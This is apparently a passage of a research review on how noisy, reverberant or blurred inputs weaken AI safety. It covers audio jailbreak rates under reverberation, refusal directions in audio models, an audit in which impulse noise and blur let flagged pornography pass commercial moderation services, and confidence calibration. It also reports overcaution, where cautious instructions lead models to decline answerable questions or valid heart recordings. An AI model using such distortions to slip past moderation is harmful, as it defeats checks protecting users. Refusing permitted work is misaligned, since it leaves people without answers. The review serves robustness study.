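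| Effect | Words Whisper misheard | Average change, five models | Change in Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper effect (quieter, muffled, slight hiss) | 9% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Single echo | 9% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Guitar reverberation | 16% | +15.6 | +21.0 |
| Room reverberation | 38% | +25.6 | +9.6 |
| Railway reverberation | 48% | +26.4 | +13.5 |

In English, clean speech did not raise the average harmful-response rate, which was 2.0 percent for clean speech and 2.4 percent for typed text. The two effects that caused few transcription errors barely changed the rate, while all three kinds of reverberation raised it considerably. Qwen2-Audio did worst with the guitar effect, the reverberation that left the words clearest. This resembles the peak at intermediate resolutions that Song and colleagues found with printed pages, but three kinds of reverberation are too few to establish a curve.

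Transcription errors don't fully explain the rise in harmful responses. A single echo caused fewer errors in Spanish than in English (5 percent compared with 9 percent), but it raised the average harmful-response rate in Spanish by 13 percentage points. Either the models' safety training is weaker in Spanish, or echo affects refusal even when the models can make out the words, or some of the figures are wrong.

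The figures may well contain errors. For Spanish, four of the five models have the same rates under the whisper effect as under railway reverberation. With guitar reverberation, DiVA scores 34.71 percent in Spanish, German and Italian. Even in English, two pairs of models share the same rate to two decimal places. Some of these matches could be coincidence, but together they suggest copying errors. The large rise across several models and three kinds of reverberation is more believable than any individual figure.

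The judge, Llama Guard, is another weak point. Roh and colleagues checked it by hand on 50 replies in each of five languages and found few errors. All of those replies were to speech with echo, and none was in English. They did not check it on replies to speech with reverberation, which produced the largest effects and probably the most garbled conversations.

Results for accented English make this more worrying. Room reverberation raised the harmful-response rate by about 30 points across six accents, while Whisper's word error rate was 73 percent. It is odd that models gave so many harmful answers to requests that were so hard to make out. A few very inaccurate transcripts may have inflated the error rate, or the models may have recognized the speech better than Whisper did. Llama Guard may also have marked some replies as unsafe although they answered a different question.

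### Why the results for Qwen2-Audio differ

In SPIRIT, Qwen2-Audio gave no harmful answers under random noise. In the study by Roh and colleagues, it gave harmful answers to 12–23% of English requests with reverberation. The two studies used different requests, judges and kinds of distortion, and the amount of mishearing also differed.

The requests and judge probably aren't the main reason. The reverberation study used the same requests and judge to test a mild whisper effect, which muffled the speech and added a little white noise, and Qwen2-Audio's rate stayed below 2 percent. SPIRIT's narrower definition of a harmful reply may still have hidden a few failures.

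A more plausible explanation is that Qwen2-Audio got more words wrong under reverberation than under random noise. Whisper got at most 4 percent of the words wrong in SPIRIT's randomly noisy recordings, compared with 16 to 48 percent under reverberation. However, Whisper's error rate is an imperfect guide to Qwen2-Audio's. In a separate test on recorded audiobooks, white noise of the same nominal strength raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 3 to 28 percent. If noise caused as many errors on the harmful questions, recognition errors alone don't weaken the model's refusals, and something particular to reverberation must matter.

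Researchers could settle this by applying noise and reverberation to the same set of recordings, asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe each one, and scoring every reply with both judges. If the two distortions still had different effects at equal transcription accuracy, the kind of distortion would be the cause.

### Background noise and sycophancy

*Hearing is Believing?* found no consistent effect of background noise on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) had models answer spoken questions, then gave them misleading feedback. For two models, Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o-mini's audio version, they added café chatter or forest sounds at three volumes that left accuracy intact.

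Without noise, Qwen2-Audio abandoned about 41 percent of its correct answers to arithmetic questions. The median rate across the three volumes was 38 percent with café noise and 39 percent with forest noise. These percentages appear to be based on only 47 correct answers, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for each kind of feedback, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

On moral questions with the loudest noise, GPT-4o-mini abandoned fewer of its correct answers (5 to 7 percent, compared with 11 percent in quiet) and accepted valid corrections about twice as often. This pattern appeared with both kinds of noise and may deserve another look, but the samples were again small.

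Switching from text to speech had a much larger effect. Averaged over three models, misleading feedback overturned 14 percent of correct answers when both the question and the feedback were typed, and 42 percent when both were spoken. As with noisy images, comparing noisy speech with typed text could make an effect of the format look like an effect of noise. The study is also only indirect evidence about refusal, since a model can abandon a correct arithmetic answer and still refuse to explain how to make a poison.

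### Where refusal depends on the language model

If refusal depends mostly on a language model that learned it from text, bad sound could weaken it by changing what that model receives. Foo and Lee tested the first part of this idea in five audio models. They compared the model's scores for first words that usually begin a refusal ("Sorry") with its scores for those that begin an answer ("Sure"):

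G = log(sum of e^z over refusal words) − log(sum of e^z over answer words)

Here z is the score for each word, and a higher G means a stronger lean toward refusal. For harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average G of 6.85, which corresponds to refusal words being about 940 times as likely as answer words. Foo and Lee then found the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's internal vectors and removed it at different points, one at a time. Removing it in a middle layer of the language model lowered G by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model lowered G by only 0.01. The largest effects in the other four models were also inside the language model.

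A direction learned from typed requests worked almost as well on speech, producing 99 percent of the effect. This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken refusals draw on the refusal behavior of the original text model. The size of the effect is less certain because only the harmless requests followed templates, so part of the direction may reflect wording. With naturally worded harmless requests, the drop in G was only 1.79. A lower G also didn't always change the reply. Removing the direction turned 75 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

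Damage to the sound may still matter, because the language model receives the sound only through the encoder. Blanking the encoder's output lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's G by 4.7. Djanibekov and colleagues also stopped nearly all their attacks on Qwen2-Audio by restoring clean values in either the encoder or the language model, as expected if damage passes from one to the other. Foo and Lee used only clean synthetic speech, so their results don't show whether noise or reverberation lowers G. Measuring G on clean and degraded versions of the same recordings would be a fairly easy next step.

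### Rooms, telephones and microphones

A broader test includes several common kinds of damage but does not separate their effects. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The average harmful-response rate was 7 percent for the clean recordings. They then made 20 randomly edited versions of each recording, with changes to speed and pitch, codec conversion, and added noise, reverberation and silence. For 22 percent of the requests, at least one version drew a harmful answer.

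This comparison uses one clean attempt but up to 20 edited ones, so the extra attempts could explain some of the increase. Playing each clean recording 20 times would show how much. The failures were also concentrated in certain requests. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 77 percent of the time.

An instruction to be cautious cut the 22 percent to 2 percent, but refusals of harmless requests in clean speech rose from 17 to 46 percent.

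Feng and colleagues note that their synthetic recordings may not represent real microphones, environmental noise or playback through a loudspeaker. The other refusal studies discussed here have the same limitation. Yao and colleagues used human speakers for 100 arithmetic questions and got results consistent with those from synthetic speech, but they left microphone quality to future work.

These studies therefore don't report separate refusal rates for a telephone codec, dropped packets, wind, a distant microphone in a real room or another person talking over the user. They also don't compare how often models refuse harmless but sensitive requests in clear and degraded speech. It would also be useful to know how often a model asks the speaker to repeat a request it couldn't make out.

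## Audits of commercial image-moderation services

The experiments described so far tested the model that answers the user. Many products also run a separate classifier that flags harmful images, either before the model receives them or before anyone sees the model's output. If poor image quality makes this classifier miss a harmful image, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals, and a photo-sharing site may not have an answering model.

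OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows how much a product can depend on these checks. One model screens the written request, and another examines any uploaded pictures and the finished image. When OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce sexual images, the checks blocked 89.1 percent of attempts. Another 10.4 percent produced safe images, and 0.5 percent produced unsafe images that the checks missed. The card gives no results for blurred or noisy uploads.

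Smaller developers can send images to a moderation service instead of building their own classifier. The form of the result depends on the company. OpenAI offers a free service that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each type of harm. Amazon's Rekognition returns labels such as "Graphic Violence" and, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel* page, leaves out those with less than 50 percent confidence unless the developer changes the setting. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* page lists five categories, each with a likelihood. All three services leave the final decision to the developer, and OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy.

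Developers have little evidence of how well these services handle poor-quality photographs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text. Outside audits have also concentrated on text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which covers five commercial text services, notes that few researchers had studied services other than OpenAI's and one of Google's.

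### Early tests on teapots and cats

The first tests of cloud image services examined ordinary image labels. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added random black and white specks to 100 photographs, increasing the density until Google's service returned completely different labels for each one. People could still recognize the objects. Filtering out the noise before sending the image mostly restored the original labels. They warned that noise might also get inappropriate pictures past a content filter, but they didn't test that.

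Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, applied noise, rotation and color removal to 100 photographs of cats. They report that the services of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai failed on the noisy images nearly every time, and Amazon's about half the time. They counted any wrong top label as a failure. By that measure, Microsoft's service failed on 42 of the 100 photographs before any change.

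### The 2026 audit

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by starting only from images that each service had flagged. They sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's moderation services. The main comparison used 1,000 images from LSPD, a pornography-detection dataset. For OpenAI's service, they added 3,010 images from the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, a general image-safety benchmark, and 11,605 captioned images from Hateful Memes.

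They made seven kinds of change: two forms of blur, Gaussian noise, impulse noise (the black and white specks), grayscale, inverted colors, and swapped color channels. Their measure is

unsafe-to-safe rate of T = number of images x with f(x) = unsafe and f(T(x)) = safe ÷ number of images x with f(x) = unsafe

Here f is the service's decision and T is the change. Because Amazon and Google don't return a plain yes or no, Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label or Google rated a relevant category "likely" or "very likely".

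Grayscale, inversion and channel swapping have no strength setting. Blur and noise do, and enough of either will destroy any picture. The auditors therefore set a limit with MS-SSIM, a measure that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images at several resolutions and gives identical images a score of 1. For a limit τ, they used

ε(x, τ) = the largest tested strength ε for which MS-SSIM(x, changed x) ≥ τ

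The strength can therefore differ from image to image. At a limit of 0.6, impulse noise changed 46 percent of Amazon's "unsafe" decisions to "safe", compared with 32 percent of Google's and 30 percent of OpenAI's. The difference between Google and OpenAI is within sampling error.

The two milder fixed changes had much smaller effects on pornography, but not on the other images:

| Service and images | First flagged as unsafe | Changed by grayscale | Changed by channel swap |
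|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, pornography | 962 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Google, pornography | 985 of 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, pornography | 912 of 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI, UnsafeBench | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI, Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% | 14.1% |

On altered UnsafeBench images, OpenAI's service missed self-harm most often, then sexual content, then violence. This ranking is based on an average over all the alterations, including inverted colors, so it may not hold for blur or noise alone. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 704 flagged images showed self-harm.

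One likely reason for the gap between pornography and UnsafeBench is that more of the flagged UnsafeBench images were borderline. OpenAI's service flagged 91 percent of the pornography sample but only 23 percent of the UnsafeBench images, some of which are harmless. If an image scores just above the threshold, a small drop in its score is enough to remove the flag. Flagged self-harm images may also have been borderline, because self-harm can be hard to recognize even in clean images. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that Microsoft's moderation service classified clean images with 65 percent accuracy in a dataset of hangings and 88 percent in one of sexual content. The auditors could test this explanation for OpenAI's service by checking whether the decisions that changed had started with low scores.

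OpenAI's service detects hate and harassment only in text inputs, and returns a score of zero for both when it receives an image alone. The auditors sent each meme from Hateful Memes as an image alone, so the service must have flagged the 1,337 memes for sexual content, violence or self-harm. The 13.6 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how well the service recognizes hateful memes when the images are degraded.

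### Decisions that change by chance

Starting from flagged images has a drawback, because a service may not give the same answer twice. If it flags image i with probability pᵢ on each query, then even with no change to the images,

expected unsafe-to-safe rate = sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ sum of pᵢ

Suppose a service always flags 900 of 1,000 images and flags each of the other 100 half the time. The first query flags about 950 images. If the same images are submitted again, about 25 of those 950 pass, a rate of 2.6 percent. This exceeds the grayscale effect that the audit found for either Amazon or Google.

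Alecci and colleagues report no repeat queries of unchanged images, so the size of this effect is unknown. Repeat tests on text give mixed hints. In *SITO* (2026), a commercial text-safety service changed its decision at least once in three identical runs for 74 of 2,332 cases, or 3.2 percent. OpenAI's service seems steadier. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran it five times on 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful, and the share of harmful prompts it detected varied by about 0.1 percentage points. About five prompts that each had an even chance of being flagged could cause that much variation.

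If OpenAI's service is as consistent with images, chance explains almost none of its 4.2 percent under grayscale. For Amazon and Google, the grayscale results amount to 17 and 11 images, and chance could explain some or all of them. Chance can't plausibly explain rates of 30 to 46 percent under impulse noise.

Even if a service always gives the same decision for the same file, re-saving a borderline image might change the decision. A good control would be to send each flagged image twice more, once untouched and once re-saved at high quality, and compare how often the decision changes in each case with how often it changes under blur or noise.

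### Harmless images and the strength of the changes

The audit doesn't count images that the service originally passed but flagged after a change. On UnsafeBench, grayscale made OpenAI's service miss 115 images it had flagged. If grayscale also made it flag 5 percent of the 2,306 images it had originally passed, the total number flagged would stay the same. The service would then have become less consistent rather than more lenient. The matched design described earlier would distinguish the two. This omission matters less for the impulse-noise results on pornography, where only 15 to 88 images passed originally, too few for new flags to offset hundreds of misses.

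The rates for blur and noise lie somewhere between average-case and adversarial fragility. They don't estimate how often moderation misses ordinary photographs, because the auditors applied the strongest tested change within the limit to every image, and most photographs people upload have much less noise than that. They also aren't a true worst case, because a weaker setting sometimes does more damage than a stronger one, as Saxena and colleagues found when measuring accuracy.

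In a separate analysis with no similarity limit, the auditors found that 86 to 100 percent of the flagged pornographic images passed OpenAI's service at one or more tested strengths of blur or noise, depending on the kind. These figures are hard to interpret because a picture may show nothing recognizable at the highest strengths, and passing it would then be reasonable. The service's yes-or-no flag also can't indicate that an image is too damaged to judge, so the audit can't separate a missed harmful image from one that no longer shows any harm. Ratings by human viewers would help, including at the 0.6 limit, because a blurred picture and a speckled one with equal MS-SSIM scores may not be equally easy to recognize.

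Some of the seven changes have little to do with sensors. Inversion had the largest effect of the three fixed changes in every comparison, affecting 6 to 44 percent of decisions on pornography, but no ordinary camera fault turns a photograph into a negative. Swapped color channels are more likely to come from a software bug than from a lens. Grayscale is more realistic because many security cameras record in black and white at night. Blur and Gaussian noise are also reasonable stand-ins for poor focus and dim light. Impulse noise resembles faulty pixels or transmission errors, but few photographs have as much of it as the 0.6 limit probably allows. The seven changes don't include JPEG compression, low resolution or underexposure, which are among the most common problems in real uploads.

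### What open guard models report

A guard model is a classifier, often built from a vision-language model, that developers can run on their own computers. Xu and colleagues tested their guard model, SafeVision, on a benchmark with nine categories of harmful images and one of safe images. Its accuracy was 92.0 percent on the original images, 91.6 percent with Gaussian noise, 90.3 percent at 90 percent of the original resolution, and 90.6 percent with a red filter.

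SafeVision looks much steadier than the commercial services, but the results aren't comparable. Reducing images to 90 percent resolution is much milder than the shrinking that some hosted services apply to large photographs, and the paper doesn't report how strong the noise was.

The measures also differ. SafeVision's figures are net changes in accuracy, so a newly missed weapon and a newly corrected false alarm cancel out, whereas the audit would count only the newly missed images. The drop probably isn't just confusion between types of harm, because on clean images the model scored almost the same when it only had to separate safe from unsafe (92.3 percent). Xu and colleagues could settle the question by publishing how many harmful images SafeVision caught in clean form but missed in degraded form.

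Alecci and colleagues left tests of open guard models for future work. Running the same images and changes through SafeVision and the three commercial services would be a useful next step. Because SafeVision is open, researchers could also see where in its processing the signal of harm gets lost.

### Testing a service that people use

An audit of a deployed service tests everything between the upload and the decision. That can include resizing, noise filtering and the company's choice of threshold, which a laboratory test of the model alone leaves out. Goodman and Wei suspected that Amazon's service did better than its rivals in 2019 because it cleaned up images first, but they couldn't inspect the service to check. For the same reason, Alecci and colleagues can show that impulse noise gets pornography past all three services, but they can't determine why it does.

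Deployed services can also change without notice. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, repeatedly sent the same photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's general image-labeling services over 11 months. The answers changed, and the companies had not clearly told developers that this could happen. An audit therefore describes a service only at the time of testing, and a developer who relies on it should repeat the test occasionally with a fixed set of images.

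OpenAI's moderation model may have been more stable. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the service, but its model page lists only one dated version, from September 2024. A code example in OpenAI's current guide uses the service to check the input and output of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a new product can easily combine a recent answering model with a much older image classifier. The audit's results apply directly to such a product, but not to OpenAI's own image generator, which uses a different safety model.

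Even for products that use the audited services, the rates depend on the thresholds the auditors chose. A site that also blocked images Google rated "possible" would miss fewer degraded images, but it would probably block more beach holiday photographs. The auditors could recalculate the results for OpenAI and Google at several thresholds from the scores and ratings those services return. For Amazon they might need new queries, because Amazon doesn't return labels below the minimum confidence setting.

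## Degraded input without a harmful request

A user photographs a medicine label in poor light and asks how much to take. The label gives a dose of 2.5 milligrams, but the decimal point is lost in the blur and the model confidently answers 25. The request contained nothing harmful for the model to refuse, but the answer could still put someone in hospital.

Harmlessness depends on abstaining when an image is too poor to read, as well as on refusing harmful requests. A robot that misperceives its surroundings could also cause harm. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, found that blur, blocked-out patches and heavy JPEG compression cut a simulated robot's success on harmless tasks from 94.2 to 65.9 percent on average, while unsafe actions occurred in at most 3.8 percent of runs.

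### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, which many commercial services don't reveal. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies, for example 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its n answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

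ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ n) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports an extreme example of overconfidence. On 2,000 questions about clean photographs, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average internal confidence of 99.9 percent but got only 55.6 percent right. Every answer fell into the top confidence group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) was 99.9 − 55.6, or 44.3 percentage points. Confidence this uniform is almost no help in separating right answers from wrong ones.

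*Know What You do Not Know* tested whether models state lower confidence as image corruption makes them less accurate. Three older models, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, answered 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting questions about corrupted images. The images had Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severity levels.

On the easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. Accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, but confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly on the hard questions. For counting, the models' 95 percent confidence intervals usually contained the right number less than 25 percent of the time.

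When asked what was on a sheep with an ear tag, GPT-4V identified the tag in the clean image with 95 percent confidence. At severity 3 it answered with 100 percent confidence that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, and at severity 4 it answered with 90 percent confidence that the sheep wore a blue blanket. It did not describe the image as too noisy until severity 5. Claude did a little better with a blurred photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Over the first three severities, it still named the right city as its confidence fell from 90 to 70 percent. It then placed the bridge at Lake Como in Italy with 75 percent confidence.

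With only 36 questions and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a change between neighboring severity levels is weak evidence of a real effect. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

Gemini blocked eight harmless images on safety grounds in about 1,040 queries on the easy and hard questions, a rate of 0.8 percent. These blocks were probably perception errors too, but they left the user with no answer rather than a wrong one.

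### Confidence in fog

Newer models can be just as overconfident, at least when they are small. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to identify an object inside a red box from four options. They calculated the brightness of each point as

foggy brightness = t × original brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness, where t = e^(−3.912 × z ÷ V)

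Here z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. An object at distance V keeps 2 percent of its contrast, since e^(−3.912) is 0.02. This gives severity a physical meaning, although the distances are estimates from another model.

Qwen3-VL-2B got 99 percent of questions right on clean images, 97 percent at a visibility of 62.5 meters, 74 percent at 15.6 meters and 38 percent at 7.8 meters. At 3.9 meters it scored 25 percent, no better than chance. The table gives results for all five models at 7.8 meters. The last two columns show how often each model declined to answer when the researchers added a fifth option, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

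| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Declined, "too unclear" | Declined, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 85% | 72% | 95% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 68% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 39% | none given | 100% | 99% |

In the first four models, an option to decline was a much better signal than a confidence score. Even when told to give a low number if the image was unclear, two of the models reported 90 and 96 percent confidence with visibility below 2 meters. SmolVLM2's results are less useful because it also chose the "too unclear" option for 96 percent of the clean images.

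The option to decline had little effect on yes-or-no questions. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the boxed object was, say, a car, the first four models declined at most 10 percent of the time at 7.8 meters. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" to almost everything with an internal confidence of 92 percent or more. This is worrying for safety checks, which are often yes-or-no questions. A model asked whether a dark photograph shows a weapon may answer "no" because the image is too dark for it to see one.

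Testing with the standard fog corruption in ImageNet-C would not have revealed any of this, because its five severities correspond to visibilities of about 55 to 110 meters, where these models were nearly as accurate as on clean images.

Rescaling confidence scores is unlikely to solve the problem. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by the same rule. It improved calibration under mild degradation but worsened it in severe low light, because the scores there were nearly constant and carried too little information to rescale. Asking models to reason step by step may not help either. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), doing so pushed confidence to or near 100 percent in six of eight models, regardless of how many input channels were corrupted.

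Poor images can also do more damage when combined with other errors. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models with blurred images and misleading documents from a search. Accuracy fell from 92–94 percent on clean inputs to 41–60 percent under stress, and the two problems together reduced every model's accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. A model that misreads a medicine's label and then looks the medicine up could face both problems.

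### Whether larger models cope better

There is little direct evidence on whether larger models avoid these failures. Erol compared SmolVLM2-500M with the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 15 times as many parameters, on 100 images that both had described or answered questions about correctly. Under mild Gaussian blur, each model got three wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval for each model's drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

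Results from two more models suggest that size and compression might matter. The uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97 images right both before and after blurring, while a 3-billion-parameter version fell from 81 to 77. But the first two models started at 100 percent because Erol had selected images they got right, so their scores could only fall, whereas the uncompressed model could gain correct answers as well as lose them. Its apparent 3-point advantage over the compressed version may therefore come partly from how Erol chose the images.

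### Letting a model decline

Giving a model permission to decline can work well on familiar objects. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) tested six models on sorting 1,000 ImageNet photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck", after damaging the photographs with noise, blur, pixelation or a mixture of other images. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, so the result is also partly historical.

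When the models had no explicit option to decline, their accuracy fell sharply as the damage increased. When the researchers added a sentence allowing the answer "unknown" for very ambiguous images, the models declined to classify more of the badly damaged ones. The researchers report nearly perfect accuracy on the images that the models still classified. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 rarely used the option when they had to give only a label, but declined more often if they described the image first.

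Accuracy on the remaining answers can be misleading by itself, because a model can improve it by answering only the easiest questions. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, is just as important. Here is an invented example with 100 blurred medicine labels, 20 of which the model would misread:

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
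| Decline 30, including 15 it would misread | 70 | 65 | 5 | 7% |
| Decline 30 at random | 70 | 56 | 14 | 20% |
| Answer only the 10 clearest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Declining reduces the error rate only if the model declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If a wrong answer does harm W and declining does harm D, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than D ÷ W. If a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as having to take another photograph, the threshold is 2 percent. For identifying a garden flower, where a mistake might be only twice as bad as declining, it is 50 percent. A model that is 90 percent confident in every answer can't apply either threshold sensibly, because its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

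Wang and Nalisnick found that models were much worse at choosing what to decline on specialist images. They showed the models 5,000 photographs of galaxies, some of which human volunteers had disagreed about. The models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement rose, and letting the models decline helped only slightly. They also had the models describe the same image 20 times. The descriptions varied more as damage to everyday photographs increased, but they did not vary more for ambiguous galaxies, which suggests the models failed to recognize the ambiguity.

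GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error with heart recordings, declining inputs it should have accepted. The test contained 1,000 real electrocardiograms and 500 drawings of random lines, and models were supposed to decline only the drawings. GPT-4o-mini declined every drawing, but drawings made up only 36 percent of what it declined, so it must also have declined about 890 of the real recordings. Qwen2 7B got almost all of both groups right, which shows that a general model of that period could do the task. None of the heart recordings was degraded, but a model that rejects nearly all clear recordings would be of little use with blurred ones.

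### The cost of a cautious instruction

A developer worried about overconfident answers might tell a model to be careful. Gupta and Chakraborty tested the effect on 2,000 questions from each of three ordinary image datasets. Qwen3-VL-8B declined none of the VQAv2 questions under normal instructions, but 32 percent when told to answer only if the evidence was clearly visible. For LLaVA-1.6 the rate rose from 0 to 13 percent, and for Phi-3-Vision from 7 to 44 percent. This table shows what happened to the VQAv2 questions under the cautious instruction, with the last column calculated from the others:

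| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 78% | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 34% | 44% | 22% | 39% |

Phi-3-Vision declined the most questions and still had by far the highest error rate, so its refusals were poorly targeted. Qwen3-VL had a low error rate but declined nearly a third of the questions, including some that were plainly answerable. When asked where a bus was, for example, it answered "On the street" under normal instructions but "Not visible" under cautious ones.

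The rates probably overstate the problem, though. Gupta and Chakraborty counted any reply containing phrases such as "not visible" as declining. When asked whether an image contained a car, Qwen3-VL changed its answer from "No" to "Not visible", which most people would take to mean the same thing. Such replies could account for much of the 56 percent rate Qwen3-VL reached on POPE, a dataset of questions about whether objects are present. The model had also answered some of the declined questions wrongly before, so declining those may have been justified.

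To test whether the models still used the image when they declined, the researchers blurred each image heavily and measured

V = z_clean − z_blurred

Here z is the score a given layer assigns to the first word of the model's original reply. If blurring the image lowers this score a lot, V is large, which means the word depends strongly on the image. The researchers report that V remained substantial when models declined to answer, and conclude that the models could still see the answer but withheld it.

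V doesn't support a conclusion that strong. When a model declines, the first word of its reply may be "Not" or "I", so V shows that the choice to decline depends on the image. A model that declined because a photograph looked dark would also have a high V. The captions to the paper's detailed plots also describe the image's influence as weakening in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA when they declined. A better measure would track the score of the correct answer, such as "street", on the sharp and blurred images.

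The images in this test were also clean apart from the blur used to calculate V, so the declining rates don't show whether a cautious instruction helps when a photograph is of poor quality. Researchers could test this by giving the same instruction with sharp and blurred versions of each image.

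## What theory says about random noise and worst-case perturbations

If random noise sometimes makes a model fail, an attacker can usually make it fail with a much smaller change. For Gaussian noise, a formula gives how much smaller. Passing random tests is only weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker, because a model can pass thousands of them and still fail on an image that looks identical to the original. Most of this theory was developed for image classifiers, which only give each image a label, but it also applies to refusals once "failure" has a precise definition.

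### The distance to a flat boundary

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. The images on which a model fails form a region of that space, the failure set, and the edge of this region is the decision boundary. In the simplest case the boundary is flat, so all the failures lie on one side of it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the distance from an image to a flat boundary as

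d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel value, and μ is the share of noisy copies on which the model fails. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 because 1 percent of draws fall below −2.33. The minus sign makes the distance positive when μ is less than a half. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

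The derivation needs only one dimension. Moving parallel to the boundary never brings an image closer to it, so the only part of the noise that matters is the part pointing straight at the boundary. That part is a weighted sum of the noise in all the pixels. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the sum is also normal with standard deviation σ. Call it σZ, where Z is a standard normal draw. The model fails when σZ is greater than d, so

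μ = P(σZ > d) = P(Z > d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives Φ⁻¹(μ) = −d/σ, which rearranges to the formula.

### Numbers for a photograph

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 39. Nearly all of this runs parallel to the boundary, and the part perpendicular to it is typically about 0.1.

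| Failure rate under noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

A model that fails on 1 percent of noisy copies therefore also fails on an image 0.23 away from the original, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Reducing the failure rate to 1 in a million only doubles this distance.

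Even a distance of 0.5 is too small to notice. It is equivalent to changing one in nine pixel values by a single step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Yet if the boundary were that close, testing 10,000 noisy copies would have only a 0.3 percent chance of revealing any failure.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already shown that noise in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest change that alters the label, provided the decision boundary doesn't curve much. For this image √n is 388. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports results close to that. Random noise needed a median length of 39.0 to make a standard ResNet-50 classifier mislabel an image. The same kind of network got 41 percent of images right under attacks of length 0.12, so the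 median attack needed was shorter than 0.12, and the random noise was more than 300 times as long as that attack.

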